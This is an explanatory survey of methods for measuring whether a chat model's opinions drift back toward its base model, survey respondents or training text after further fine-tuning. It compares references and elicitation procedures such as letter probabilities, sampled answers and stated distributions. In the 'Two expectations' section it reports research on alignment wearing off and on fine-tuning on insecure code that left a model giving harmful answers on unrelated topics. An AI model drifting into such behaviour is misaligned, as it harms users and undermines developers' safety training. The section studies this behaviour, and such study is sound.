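# Measuring whether a chat model's opinions drift back toward base-model and human opinion distributions

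## What it means for a chat model's opinions to drift back

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next word is after any stretch of text. Developers train it further, in several stages, to make a chat model, which answers questions as an assistant. This training also changes its answers to questions on which people disagree, such as whether the state should execute murderers. It usually narrows the range of answers, so that a model that used to produce a spread of views produces nearly the same one each time. Many chat models are then trained again, when a company adapts one to its business or a researcher teaches it a new task, and the answers can shift again. Reversion is a shift at this later stage that brings the answers closer to a reference, which may be the model's own answers before it became an assistant, people's answers to a survey, or the views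 in a body of text.

### How a chat model is made

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer gives the model the beginning of a document, such as a news article or a forum thread, and adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, to make the words that came next more probable. A model trained only this way is a base model. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, compare it to an author. Predicting the next post in a forum argument requires some representation of the person posting, and the pretraining data covers an enormous number of such people.

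After pretraining, post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer collects prompts with written responses and trains the model to make those responses probable. The calculation is the same as in pretraining, but there are far fewer texts, and all of them are examples of how an assistant should respond. The next stage, preference optimization, uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one marked as better by a person or another model. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak et al., 2025) describes three common methods. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) first trains a separate reward model to score responses the way raters would, then adjusts the chat model to produce responses that score highly, with a penalty for moving far from a reference copy. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses no reward model and raises the probability of the better response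 relative to the worse one, again measured against a reference copy. Simple preference optimization (SimPO) also removes the reference copy and only requires the better response to lead by a fixed margin.

The stages differ greatly in size. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole training pipeline for an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and two shorter stages of at most 100 billion tokens each completed the base model. SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning followed. For the larger model, which has 32 billion weights, training the base model took about 47 days and post-training took about nine. The institute released a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from every stage, so anyone can ask the model the same question before and after each one.

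Sources disagree about how deep the second part goes. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, describes an influential view that post-training adds little knowledge and mainly teaches the model a format and a style. If that is right, much of the base model's range of opinion might survive. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) argues instead that fine-tuning rewrites the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, producing a different model with no untouched original beneath it. On this account, a model can still end up near its old answers, but only if training moves it there.

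### A distribution of answers

In July 2026 the Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, asked 3,554 American adults whether they favor or oppose the death penalty for people convicted of murder. *Most Americans Favor the Death Penalty for Those Convicted of Murder* (Oliphant and Cerda, 2026) reports that 30% strongly favored it, 36% somewhat favored it, 20% somewhat opposed it and 13% strongly opposed it, while 2% refused to answer. These figures form an opinion distribution, which is the share of people who gave each answer.

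A model also has an opinion distribution. When it is given a question about the death penalty with answers lettered A to D, it assigns a probability to each letter at the point where the answer should come. Rescaled to add up to one, those four probabilities are its opinion distribution on the death penalty, and a thousand sampled answers would fall in roughly the same proportions. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) applied this method to 1,498 Pew questions in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They use "opinions" as shorthand and do not assume that the model has any of its own. When the answers are free text, researchers can sort them by stance instead. In an example from Bhatia and colleagues, a base model's response to a question about stopping immigration was neutral, while the finished model's supported immigration.

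The spread of a base model's answers follows from its pretraining loss. Suppose that answer *i* follows the question in a fraction *pᵢ* of the training text, and that the model gives it probability *qᵢ*. The average loss is −Σ *pᵢ* log *qᵢ*, which is lowest when every *qᵢ* equals *pᵢ*. A model that always answered "somewhat favor" would incur a high loss each time the text gave a different answer. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) conclude in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that pretraining pushes a model to express views in proportion to the population that wrote its text. They add that overfitting, or hints in the surrounding text about who is writing, can disturb this match. The people who write on the internet are also not a representative sample of American adults.

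Preference optimization has no such property. Under PPO's objective, the ideal model multiplies each answer's probability in the reference copy by exp(*r*/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. Here *r* is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty for straying from the reference copy. If two answers start out equally likely, a reward gap of 0.2 and a β of 0.1 make the odds e² to 1, about 7.4 to 1, or 88% against 12%. A slight but steady preference among raters can therefore produce a lopsided model, provided that their preferences depend at least partly on the opinion and not just the tone. SFT can also narrow the distribution if its example responses lean one way. Marks and colleagues describe post-training as a whole as refining a single character, the Assistant, out of the many that the base model can write.

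Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model tuned on human feedback, typically put more than 99% of its probability on one answer. Survey respondents almost never agree that closely on a contested question.

### Changes in the weights, and changes in the prompt

A chat model's answers can also change without any training. Santurkar and colleagues told models to respond as a Democrat or a member of another group, and most models' answers moved modestly closer to that group's. Marks and colleagues note that a prompt with fourteen sample conversations can make a base model act as a rudimentary assistant. A user who argues with a chat model for twenty minutes may get it to change its first answer. The weights don't change in any of these cases, so the model returns to its earlier distribution of answers in a fresh conversation without the added text.

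Reversion is a difference in the weights, the one that remains when two checkpoints receive exactly the same prompt. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) likewise separate interventions made while the model runs from those that alter its weights when they test how stable a trained preference is.

### Four changes that look alike

Suppose a chat model has settled on "somewhat favor" for the death penalty question, and someone then trains it further. The table shows four possible outcomes. The row for surveyed adults uses real data, excluding refusals, and the model rows are invented. Each gap is the share of answers, in percentage points, that would have to change for one row to match the other.

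| | Strongly favor | Somewhat favor | Somewhat oppose | Strongly oppose | Gap to base model | Gap to people | Gap to equal odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveyed US adults | 30 | 36 | 20 | 13 | 42 | 0 | 17 |
| Base model | 10 | 15 | 25 | 50 | 0 | 42 | 25 |
| Chat model | 15 | 65 | 15 | 5 | 55 | 29 | 40 |
| After movement toward the base model | 11 | 20 | 24 | 45 | 6 | 36 | 20 |
| After movement toward people | 27 | 42 | 19 | 12 | 44 | 6 | 19 |
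| After flattening | 24 | 28 | 25 | 23 | 27 | 15 | 3 |
| After movement to a new position | 85 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 75 | 55 | 60 |

Flattening is the outcome most likely to mislead. The training has only made the model more random, yet its gap to the base model has halved, from 55 points to 27, and so has its gap to the public. Anyone who measured only one of those gaps would report that the model had drifted halfway back. In general, when a chat model puts most of its probability on one answer, almost any change that makes its answers more random brings it closer to every distribution that is more spread out.

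A chat model can move toward its base model and away from human opinion. In the table it moves further from the American public, because the invented base model leans against the death penalty and the public leans in favor. Real base models are closer to survey respondents than this invented one, but not close enough for one to substitute for the other. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) had three base models and their post-trained versions answer 59 Pew questions on economics as individual survey participants. The base models came closer to the real answers than the post-trained versions in every comparison. But when measured by the same kind of gap as in the table, they beat an equal split across the four answers in only 11 of 21 comparisons. They beat it in 20 of 21 on a measure that counts answering "somewhat favor" instead of "strongly favor" as a smaller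 error than answering "strongly oppose". So base models put their probability in roughly the right part of the scale but often get the share for each answer wrong.

A chat model's opinions can also move closer to human opinions without returning to the base model's. Developers can train a model directly to match human opinion distributions, although *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) finds few papers that have tried. Whether a model is moving closer also depends on which people it is compared with. In the Pew survey, 84% of Republicans and Republican leaners favored the death penalty, compared with 51% of Democrats and Democratic leaners, so a model that moves toward one group may move away from the other.

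A new position is the easiest of the four to produce deliberately. Liu and colleagues took survey questions on which the majorities of the two US parties disagreed, and fine-tuned eleven copies of one base model, Llama-3.1-8B, each on a different mixture of the two sides' answers. Among answers that matched either party's majority, the share that matched the Democrats' ranged from 0.00 to 0.99 across the copies. A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced mixture brought all eleven to an even split. This balance came from the training mixture, and a model can reach it without recovering the opinion distribution of the base model or of any real population.

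Even if a chat model's answers drift all the way back, the model itself still differs from the one it started as. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, trained models toward a behavior, weakened that behavior with later fine-tuning, and then trained on the first kind of data again. The behavior came back faster than it had first appeared, so some trace of the earlier training had survived.

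### Two expectations

People who measure reversion tend to come to it with one of two expectations about what a return would mean.

On the first view, drift means that alignment is wearing off. A base model will continue a threat or a slur as readily as a recipe if the preceding text points that way. Post-training makes such continuations rare, and a drift back toward pretraining behavior would undo that work. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that fine-tuned models do tend to slip back in this way, which they call elasticity. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, applies the idea to a chat model that began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects after it was fine-tuned to write insecure code. Giordani compared the probability that three versions of the model gave to a violent reply. The base model and the version trained on insecure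 code gave it similar probabilities, both much higher than the chat model's. Giordani concludes that the harmful behavior was a regression to the base model rather than something newly learned.

That evidence concerns violent text, so it is only weak evidence about survey answers. Safety training doesn't set out to remove an answer like "strongly oppose" on the death penalty. Later fine-tuning also doesn't always push behavior in the same direction. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on tasks that were not necessarily harmful often had side effects on alignment, and that the direction of these effects varied by model and category. On copyright, fine-tuned versions of both models studied became safer on average.

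The second expectation is that a return toward the base model may restore human variety. It assumes that pretraining gives a model something like the public's range of views, and that post-training does harm by narrowing that range. Sorensen and colleagues hypothesized that current alignment methods can make a model match a diverse population less closely. They compared base models with their post-trained versions on survey and personality questions, and in almost every pair the base model's distribution was closer to the human one.

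This argument also has a weakness, because it assumes that the base model's distribution resembles that of the people one cares about. *Six misconceptions about large language models* warns that pretraining data have their own norms, omissions and sampling biases. In the invented example above, the return to the base model restored variety, but the resulting distribution did not match the American public's. Sorensen and colleagues also concede that a model which voices opinions in proportion to their frequency will voice common harmful ones. For a similar reason, Santurkar and colleagues decline to treat a perfect match with the public as a goal.

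A shrinking gap to the base model fits both expectations equally well. Distinguishing them requires also measuring, on the same checkpoints, whether the answers have moved closer to those of a named population and whether the model has become more likely to produce text that its developers trained it to avoid.

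## Choosing what to compare the model with

Whether a chat model's opinions have drifted back depends on whether we compare them with its base model, surveyed people or text. Only the comparison with the base model can show that later training has undone the effects of post-training. Comparisons with surveys and text measure other things, and both have errors large enough to be mistaken for drift.

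### The model's own base model

A test of reversion needs three checkpoints: a base model, the chat model trained from it, and that chat model after further training. A researcher asks all three the same questions and checks whether further training moved the chat model's answers closer to the base model's.

Olmo 3 is especially useful here because one base model has several descendants. Ettinger and colleagues trained one version to write out its reasoning before answering, another to answer directly, and a further group by applying reinforcement learning to the base model without SFT or DPO. They also published the data for each stage, so a researcher who finds a shift in opinion can look for its source.

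Other developers publish matched pairs without the data. Grief-Albert and colleagues used one such pair, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and its base model, alongside two Olmo 3 pairs. But a company may release a chat model's weights and withhold the base model, as Alibaba did with Qwen3-32B.

Researchers can also start from a base model and do the post-training themselves. *Introducing Olmicro*, published by the Allen Institute for AI on November 30, 2026, describes five small base models with 275 million to 2.7 billion weights. The release includes the training data and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints. Pretraining the smallest model takes about a day on an eight-GPU machine, so a university lab could pretrain several copies on different mixtures of text and compare their opinions. Results from models this small may not carry over to large ones.

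A recent base model is also an imperfect record of what people wrote. Ettinger and colleagues included instruction data and examples of step-by-step reasoning in the middle stage of Olmo 3's base training to prepare the model for post-training. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) warns that the makers of base models such as Llama and Mistral may have trained them on other models' output. It treats davinci-002, an older OpenAI base model, as relatively clean. If a base model has already absorbed some chat models' opinions, a model that drifts back toward it is partly drifting toward those opinions. With Olmo 3, a researcher can check for this by also comparing the model with the checkpoint from the end of the first pretraining stage.

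### When the developer keeps the base model private

Developers of frontier models do not release base versions, so outsiders cannot run this test on GPT, Claude or Gemini. Neither of the two substitutes measures reversion properly.

One option is to compare dated versions of the chat model, which requires knowing which version is answering. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues point out in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) that the name GPT-4o covered three dated versions, and that the default could change with each release. They also cite a test of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on recognizing prime numbers, in which accuracy changed by up to 60% when researchers replaced a model's March 2023 version with its June one. OpenAI has since retired both of those GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can repeat that comparison. *Toward Agentic Governance* (2026) notes that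 two evaluators who use the same undated name on different days may in effect be running different models.

Using a fixed version of a model helps, but it doesn't guarantee fixed behavior. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared answers from June and August under a Claude identifier that Anthropic documents as a fixed snapshot. One component of the measured bias halved, while a related one stayed exactly the same. The paper's explanation is that the software serving the model can change even when the weights don't, and it advises researchers to record the date of every answer as well as the model's identifier. The developer may also add a hidden system prompt (text placed before the user's question) and filter the output. Michaelov and colleagues argue that an outsider cannot separate the effects of these additions from those of the model.

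*Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* (2025) found that opinions were unstable across successive versions of one model given an identical prompt. Even when a difference between versions is reliable, outside researchers can't tell whether it came from new training data, a changed reinforcement learning objective or modified safeguards.

Comparing dated versions of a model can also suggest reversion where there is none. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) tested successive releases on pairs of politically opposed prompts and scored how consistent each model's sentiment and helpfulness were. GPT-4o scored 40%, GPT-5 scored 65%, and GPT-5.2 scored 43%. GPT-5.2's score is close to GPT-4o's, but nobody outside OpenAI knows what the base model would have scored, or whether the three releases share one. GPT-5.2 could also have given quite different answers from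 GPT-4o and still received a similar score.

The other substitute for the private base model is an open one, since base models probably learn from similar text. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) estimated the stances on eight policy issues in four open pretraining corpora (text collections). The stances correlated at 0.96 on average, but this only means that the corpora lean the same way on the same issues. The lean on free-market economic policy was about twice as strong in some corpora as in others, and a distance between opinions depends on their strength. An open base model may therefore give the right direction but the wrong distance. Using several open base models is safer. If they differ from each other by as much as the chat model has moved, the comparison can't show whether the chat model has drifted toward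 its own base model.

### Surveyed people

Santurkar and colleagues built the OpinionQA dataset from 1,498 Pew questions. The questions come from 15 polls of the American Trends Panel, a group of US adults whom Pew surveys repeatedly. A typical poll has about 100 questions and thousands of respondents. Santurkar and colleagues sorted the questions into 23 broad topics and calculated the answers of the whole sample and of 60 demographic groups, such as Democrats or people aged 65 and over. The dataset covers only the United States and is only in English.

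A sample never matches the population exactly, because some kinds of people are easier to reach than others. Pollsters correct for this with weights. For a question *q*, the human opinion distribution is

D(*q*) = Σ *wₕ* F(*h*, *q*),

where F(*h*, *q*) marks the answer that respondent *h* chose, *wₕ* is that respondent's weight, and the weights add up to one. Suppose that half of a 1,000-person sample has a college degree, compared with 35% of adults, and that 70% of graduates and 40% of everyone else support a policy. Counting everyone equally gives 55% support. Counting each graduate as 0.7 of a person and everyone else as 1.3 gives 50.5%. A shift of 4.5 points in a model's answers might well interest a researcher, and here the weights alone produce one.

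For other countries, the comparison can use GlobalOpinionQA, which Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. It combines 2,203 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys with 353 from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey. The share for each answer is the number of people in a country who chose it, divided by the number who answered the question. The shares are unweighted, so any imbalance in a national sample carries over into the reference. Each country is scored only on the questions that people there answered, so scores for two countries may be based on different questions.

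The same change in a model can move it toward one country's opinions and away from another's, as it can with US parties. On one GlobalOpinionQA question, 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians rated a strong economy as more important than a good democracy. Suppose that further training lowers a chat model's probability for "a strong economy" from 60% to 45%. The model has moved toward Americans and Turks and away from Russians. Researchers should therefore name the population before looking at the results, because with 60 groups to choose from, almost any change will bring a model closer to one of them. Durmus and colleagues also acknowledge that a national average hides disagreement within the country.

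The choice of topics matters as well as the choice of countries. *Mind the Gap* (Shankar, Vedanta and colleagues, 2026) compared models with Pew surveys from 12 Asian countries and territories, using weights that correct for the sampling design and nonresponse. Pew had interviewed people in local languages but published the questions only in English, so the researchers hired translators to produce local-language versions again. Popular models generally matched public opinion on broad social issues but consistently misrepresented views on religion, so a reference made only from the social questions would have missed the second result.

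A survey may also be out of date. The Pew survey that Grief-Albert and colleagues used dates from 2019, while the training text of the models they tested runs to 2024 or 2025. They say it is unclear whether a model reproduces the opinions of one period or a blend of several. An old survey can be misleading even when the same one is used before and after fine-tuning. Suppose that support for a policy was 40% at the time of the survey and is 50% now, and that fine-tuning raises the model's figure from 46% to 50%. The gap between the model and the survey grows from 6 points to 10, even though the gap between the model and current public opinion shrinks from 4 points to zero. Where a pollster has asked a question repeatedly, a researcher can compute the gap for several years and check whether the conclusion changes.

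### Text corpora

A researcher can also compare a model with the text it was trained on. A corpus contains no survey answers, so researchers estimate its distribution of opinions by retrieving documents about an issue, using a classifier to label each one as support, oppose or neutral, and counting the labels.

Researchers can retrieve documents by keyword or by meaning. Xu and colleagues, as described by Ceron and colleagues, collected documents containing terms related to 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion and voting rights. A keyword search like this misses documents that use other words. Ceron and colleagues searched by meaning to find test documents for their own classifier. They used embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings are close together. They averaged the embeddings of policy statements on each issue and looked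 for documents near that average. This method can return documents that share the subject but take no position on it.

For their main count, Ceron and colleagues sampled about 1.4 million English documents from six corpora, leaving out collections of code and mathematics. Two language models labeled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, with nonpolitical documents counted as neutral. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, judged stances on eight issues, including migration, the welfare state and environmental protection. The stance score for an issue is (S − O)/(S + O), where S and O are the numbers of supporting and opposing documents. In The Pile, an open pretraining corpus, 971 documents supported a larger welfare state and 447 opposed one, for a score of 0.37.

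The researchers then asked the models trained on these corpora about 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, scored the answers on the same scale from −1 to 1, and correlated the two sets of scores. The table gives the results from a revision of the 2025 study that covers Olmo 3.

| Corpus | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio | Correlation with the model's stances |
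|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, middle stage of base training | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 | 0.66 |
| Dolci SFT | Olmo 3, SFT | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 | 0.96 |
| Dolci DPO | Olmo 3, DPO | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 | 0.93 |

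Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every corpus. The post-training data contain less political content, but that content is more one-sided. The correlation for Pythia is not statistically significant, which the researchers attribute to this base model's many invalid answers.

I would trust the direction of the skew more than its size.

On a test set of news articles, the classifier found 75% of the right-leaning pieces but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, which suggests the real imbalance may be larger. But it also labeled 14% of neutral articles as left or right. It must mislabel ordinary web pages less often, since it labeled only 6% of Dolma 3 as political. Still, even a 2% error rate would account for about a third of those labels.

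Ceron and colleagues also checked the skew by counting documents from 94 news outlets. Left-leaning outlets supplied 80% to 86% of the matched documents, but this is weaker support than it appears because 74 of the 94 outlets (79%) were left-leaning.

The correlations are also imprecise because each is based on eight issues. For Falcon2, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 0.98. The pretraining corpora are also so similar that a model's stances would probably correlate almost as well with a corpus it never saw. A high correlation therefore cannot show which text gave a model its opinions, and Ceron and colleagues say that their result is not causal.

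Olmo 3's stances pointed the same way at every checkpoint and differed only in strength. On issues like these, a chat model that reverted to its base model would lean the same way, but less strongly. Flattening would look much the same, so a stance score alone is not enough to distinguish it from reversion.

### Why a corpus is not a population

After weighting, a survey counts each person once, whereas a corpus counts whatever people wrote. Suppose 90 people favor a policy and each post about it once a year, while 10 people oppose it and each post about it 50 times a year. Then 90% of the people are in favor, but about 85% of the posts are against. A corpus also leaves out people who never write about politics, and it includes a great deal of text from news organizations, companies and governments, which a pollster could not interview.

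Developers then change the proportions again. Ettinger and colleagues removed duplicate documents from Olmo 3's pretraining data and repeated documents they rated as high quality. An opinion that thousands of people copied word for word may be left in only one document, while a well-written essay may appear several times. Length also matters, because training adjusts the model on every token. A 10,000-word essay has about as much influence as a hundred 100-word comments, even though it counts the same as one comment in a tally of documents.

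A model's answers can closely match the opinions in its pretraining text and still be far from the public's. If later training moves the answers closer to that text, only a survey can show whether they have also moved closer to what people think.

### Which reference answers which question

| Question | Reference | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Has further training undone what post-training did to the model's opinions? | The model's own base model, with the original chat model as the starting point | Recent base models may have learned from other models' output |
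| Has a closed model changed between releases? | An earlier dated version | Cannot show movement toward the base model, and the cause stays hidden |
| Has a closed model moved in the direction of base models in general? | Several open base models | The distance may be wrong even if the direction is right |
| Are the answers closer to those of Americans, or of one group of them? | A recent, weighted US survey such as those behind OpinionQA | Opinions change after the survey |
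| Are they closer to those of people in another country? | A national survey, or GlobalOpinionQA | Missing weights, translation and disagreement within the country |
| Do the answers match the text the model learned from? | Stance estimates for that corpus | Classifier errors, and corpora that are hard to tell apart |
| Has the model only become more random? | Equal odds on every answer | Real opinions are sometimes close to evenly split |

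## Getting an opinion distribution out of a model

To compare a model's opinions with a reference distribution, researchers read the probabilities of the answer letters, sample written answers and have a second model classify them, or ask the model to state what share of people hold each view. These procedures can give different results for the same checkpoint. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) compared letter probabilities with stated distributions for three chat models on questions from the World Values Survey. The two procedures gave the same most likely answer on only 56% to 68% of the questions. A researcher who used one procedure before fine-tuning and the other afterwards could therefore measure a large shift even if the model's opinions had not changed.

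### Reading the probabilities of the answer letters

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes the usual method. The prompt consists of the question, the options on separate lines labeled A, B, C and so on, and the word "Answer:". The researcher takes the model's probability for each letter as the next token, ignores all other tokens, and rescales the letters' probabilities to add up to one, as in the death penalty example. If A has a probability of 0.30, B has 0.10 and other tokens share the remaining 0.60, the opinion distribution is 75% A and 25% B.

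Reading opinions from the probabilities a model assigns to the answer letters takes little compute, because a single prompt yields a whole distribution without sampling. But the probability of the letter A doesn't depend only on the opinion printed next to it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues asked 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a US Census Bureau survey on subjects such as health insurance and income. For a question with *k* options, they define A-bias as the average probability of the letter A over all orderings of the options, minus 1/*k*. An unbiased model would score zero. All the models had a substantial bias, and it was as strong in chat models as in base models.

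Asking the question with the options in every order and averaging the results corrects for a model's bias toward a particular letter. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 80% when A means "support", and 70% when A means "oppose". The first order alone suggests 80% support, and the second suggests 70% opposition. Averaged over both orders, support is 55%, and the probability of A is 75%, which is 25 points higher than it would be without a bias toward A.

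After this correction, the base models' answers were close to an even split on every question, including whether the person had given birth in the past year, to which most Americans answer no. Chat models' answers varied more from question to question but were still closer to an even split than to the census. Even GPT-4 was closer to the census on only 6 of the 25 questions. These questions were about facts of a person's life, not opinions, but when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used opinion surveys, models again appeared closest to whichever groups were most evenly divided.

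When a base model's answers are this close to an even split, reversion looks the same as flattening. Letter probabilities can distinguish the two only on questions where the base model's averaged answers clearly differ from an even split, so researchers should check for that difference first. The newest base models tested were from the Llama 3 family. Base models with instruction data in their training, such as Olmo 3, may do better.

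A chat model may begin its response with "Sure" or decline to answer instead of starting with a letter. The letter probabilities then describe a response that the model would rarely write. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the most likely letter with the written answer on 414 Pew questions. The two differed 66% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and 13% of the time for the largest. When the prompt included a sample question ending in "Answer: C", the largest model favored C as its first token about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under a strict instruction without the sample, though its written answers were spread more evenly.

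Those models are old, but a larger comparison also found letter probabilities fragile. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) collected 32 million simulated survey answers from ten open models using eight methods. They varied the order and labeling of the options and measured how well a model's answers agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For models with 32 to 70 billion weights, agreement was 0.27 for first-token probabilities and 0.76 for written answers that the model then classified. They recommend against using token probabilities, but their aim was to predict how particular people would answer, and they do not extend their conclusions to studies of a model's own alignment. Token probabilities are still useful for measuring reversion, because base and chat models can receive exactly the same prompt and no judge is needed.

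For reasoning models, Ahnert and colleagues read the probabilities at the first token after the reasoning text. These probabilities depend on the reasoning the model happened to produce, so a researcher has to sample the reasoning several times and average the probabilities.

### Sampling written answers and classifying them

People rarely send a chat model multiple-choice survey questions, so a researcher can get closer to normal use by turning each question into an ordinary message. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) uses a language model to rewrite each question as one or two sentences that a user might type. The rewriting model sees the answer options so that the message covers the right subject, but its instructions tell it not to list them or express an opinion. The researcher then sends the message many times, each time in a new conversation. A judge model labels the stance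 of each response, and the shares of the labels form the opinion distribution.

This procedure measures the positions users would encounter, including hedged ones. But it is the most expensive, and the judge makes mistakes and may make them more often for one checkpoint than another.

The result also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. At a temperature of 1, it samples tokens according to the model's probabilities. Lower temperatures favor the most likely token, and at 0 the software always picks it. For example, if a one-word answer has a probability of 80% and the only alternative has 20%, the first answer appears 80% of the time at a temperature of 1, about 88% at 0.7 and always at 0. Published studies have used all three settings, so the spread of opinions they report can differ even for the same model.

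The answer format also affects how closely a model matches human opinion. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) asked three chat models 158 Pew questions related to gender as multiple choice, as open questions, and as a series of statements to rate for agreement. Of the three models, Mistral's was closest to the American public on multiple-choice and open questions but furthest from it on ratings. Google's Gemma showed the reverse pattern. Part of this difference comes from averaging and rescaling the separate ratings into one distribution, which can bring a model's answers closer to the public's without the model representing public opinion any better.

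### Asking the model to state the distribution

In this procedure, researchers give the model a question, its answer options and usually a population, such as American adults. They ask for the percentage of people who would choose each option, in a fixed format that a program can read. One response contains the full distribution.

Stated distributions often match surveys best. Ahnert and colleagues found that asking models to state a distribution produced well-aligned answers on all four of their surveys. *BehaviorBench* (2026) reports that most general-purpose models describe human behavior more accurately than they simulate it, while models trained on behavioral data tend to be better at simulating it. One of these, Centaur-70B, ranked second for its simulated distributions and last for its stated ones. Further training can therefore improve one kind of distribution without improving the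 other.

A stated distribution is an estimate of what people think, and it may be largely unrelated to the answers the model gives. Liu, Kaneko and Chu measured entropy on a scale where 1 is an even split. People's answers averaged 0.77, stated distributions 0.83 to 0.87, and letter probabilities 0.17 to 0.51. So the same models looked more evenly divided than people when they stated a distribution, but much less divided when measured by letter probabilities.

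Flat stated distributions can also produce misleading matches. Liu, Kaneko and Chu ranked 66 countries and regions by how closely people's answers there matched the stated distributions of an Olmo chat model. Mongolia came second, even though the model had seen almost no Mongolian text, because Mongolians' answers and the model's were both close to an even split.

One proposed solution is to combine the two distributions:

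D = *w* D(letters) + (1 − *w*) D(stated),

where *w* is between 0 and 1. Liu, Kaneko and Chu choose *w* to keep the model's own most likely answer on top while changing the stated distribution as little as possible. Across six models, this raised the share of questions on which the top answer matched from 72% to 96%, and it increased the gap to human answers from 29 to 34 points. The combination may be useful for simulating a population. For measuring reversion it is better to keep the two apart, because they can move separately. Grief-Albert and colleagues found Qwen3-14B and its base model almost equally accurate at stating the public's answers but far apart when answering as individuals.

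### Why chat models can describe a distribution but not sample from it

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%. It answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B, so the instruction affected its answers, but it still did not produce the requested mixture. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it correctly gave 70% and 30%.

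Jang and colleagues combined 20 Pew questions with five personas (short descriptions of a respondent's age, race, party and so on) and asked GPT-4o each of the 100 combinations 50 times at a temperature of 1. For 57 combinations, all 50 answers were identical. On a larger set of 100 questions, they pooled the answers of 100 personas, and the results differed from Pew's by 46 points. When the model stated the public's answers directly, without personas, the gap was 22 points. Choosing personas to match the real respondents did not reduce the gap.

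Raising the temperature cannot fix this. If two answers' scores (the numbers the model turns into probabilities) differ by *g*, the odds between them at temperature *T* are exp(*g*/*T*) to 1. Jang and colleagues measured gaps of more than 14 on some tasks. With a gap of 14, the odds are about 1.2 million to 1 at a temperature of 1. At 2, the highest OpenAI allows, they are still about 1,100 to 1. A 70–30 split would require a temperature between 16 and 17.

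Post-training appears to make models worse at matching a requested distribution. In all three model families that Jang and colleagues tested, the chat model was further from the requested distributions than its base model. Olmo 2's average error rose from 24 points in the base model to 32 after SFT, 41 after DPO and 44 after reinforcement learning. Further pretraining on code did not have this effect in Qwen2.5. The base models were not reliable either, and each failed on two of the five tasks.

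Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, found the same failure in a small Qwen chat model. When they described a coin that should land on heads 0.5% of the time, the model gave heads a probability of 68%. The best remedy without training removed only 19% of the error across their tests. They then trained the model by rewarding outcomes it produced too rarely and penalizing those it produced too often, after which it gave heads a probability of 4%.

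Lopsided sampled answers are therefore weak evidence that a model has lost its representation of other views. If later training happens to repair sampling, the answers will spread out, and the model may seem to return to its base distribution even though its stated distribution hasn't changed. Measuring both the sampled and stated distributions at every checkpoint would reveal this.

Varying the prompt restores some of the spread. When Jang and colleagues randomized the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the persona, the gap to the Pew results fell from 46 to 36 points. Changes to spacing and punctuation had almost no effect. The measured spread therefore depends partly on how many versions of a prompt the researcher uses, so every checkpoint needs the same set of prompts.

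### Prompting a base model

A base model continues a document, so it may follow a lone question with another question. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) asked base models political questions directly, with an instruction to respond "yes" or "no". Usually neither word was among the ten most likely next tokens. Rescaling two such small probabilities to sum to one would produce a distribution that meant very little, so researchers should also report how much probability the valid answers had before rescaling.

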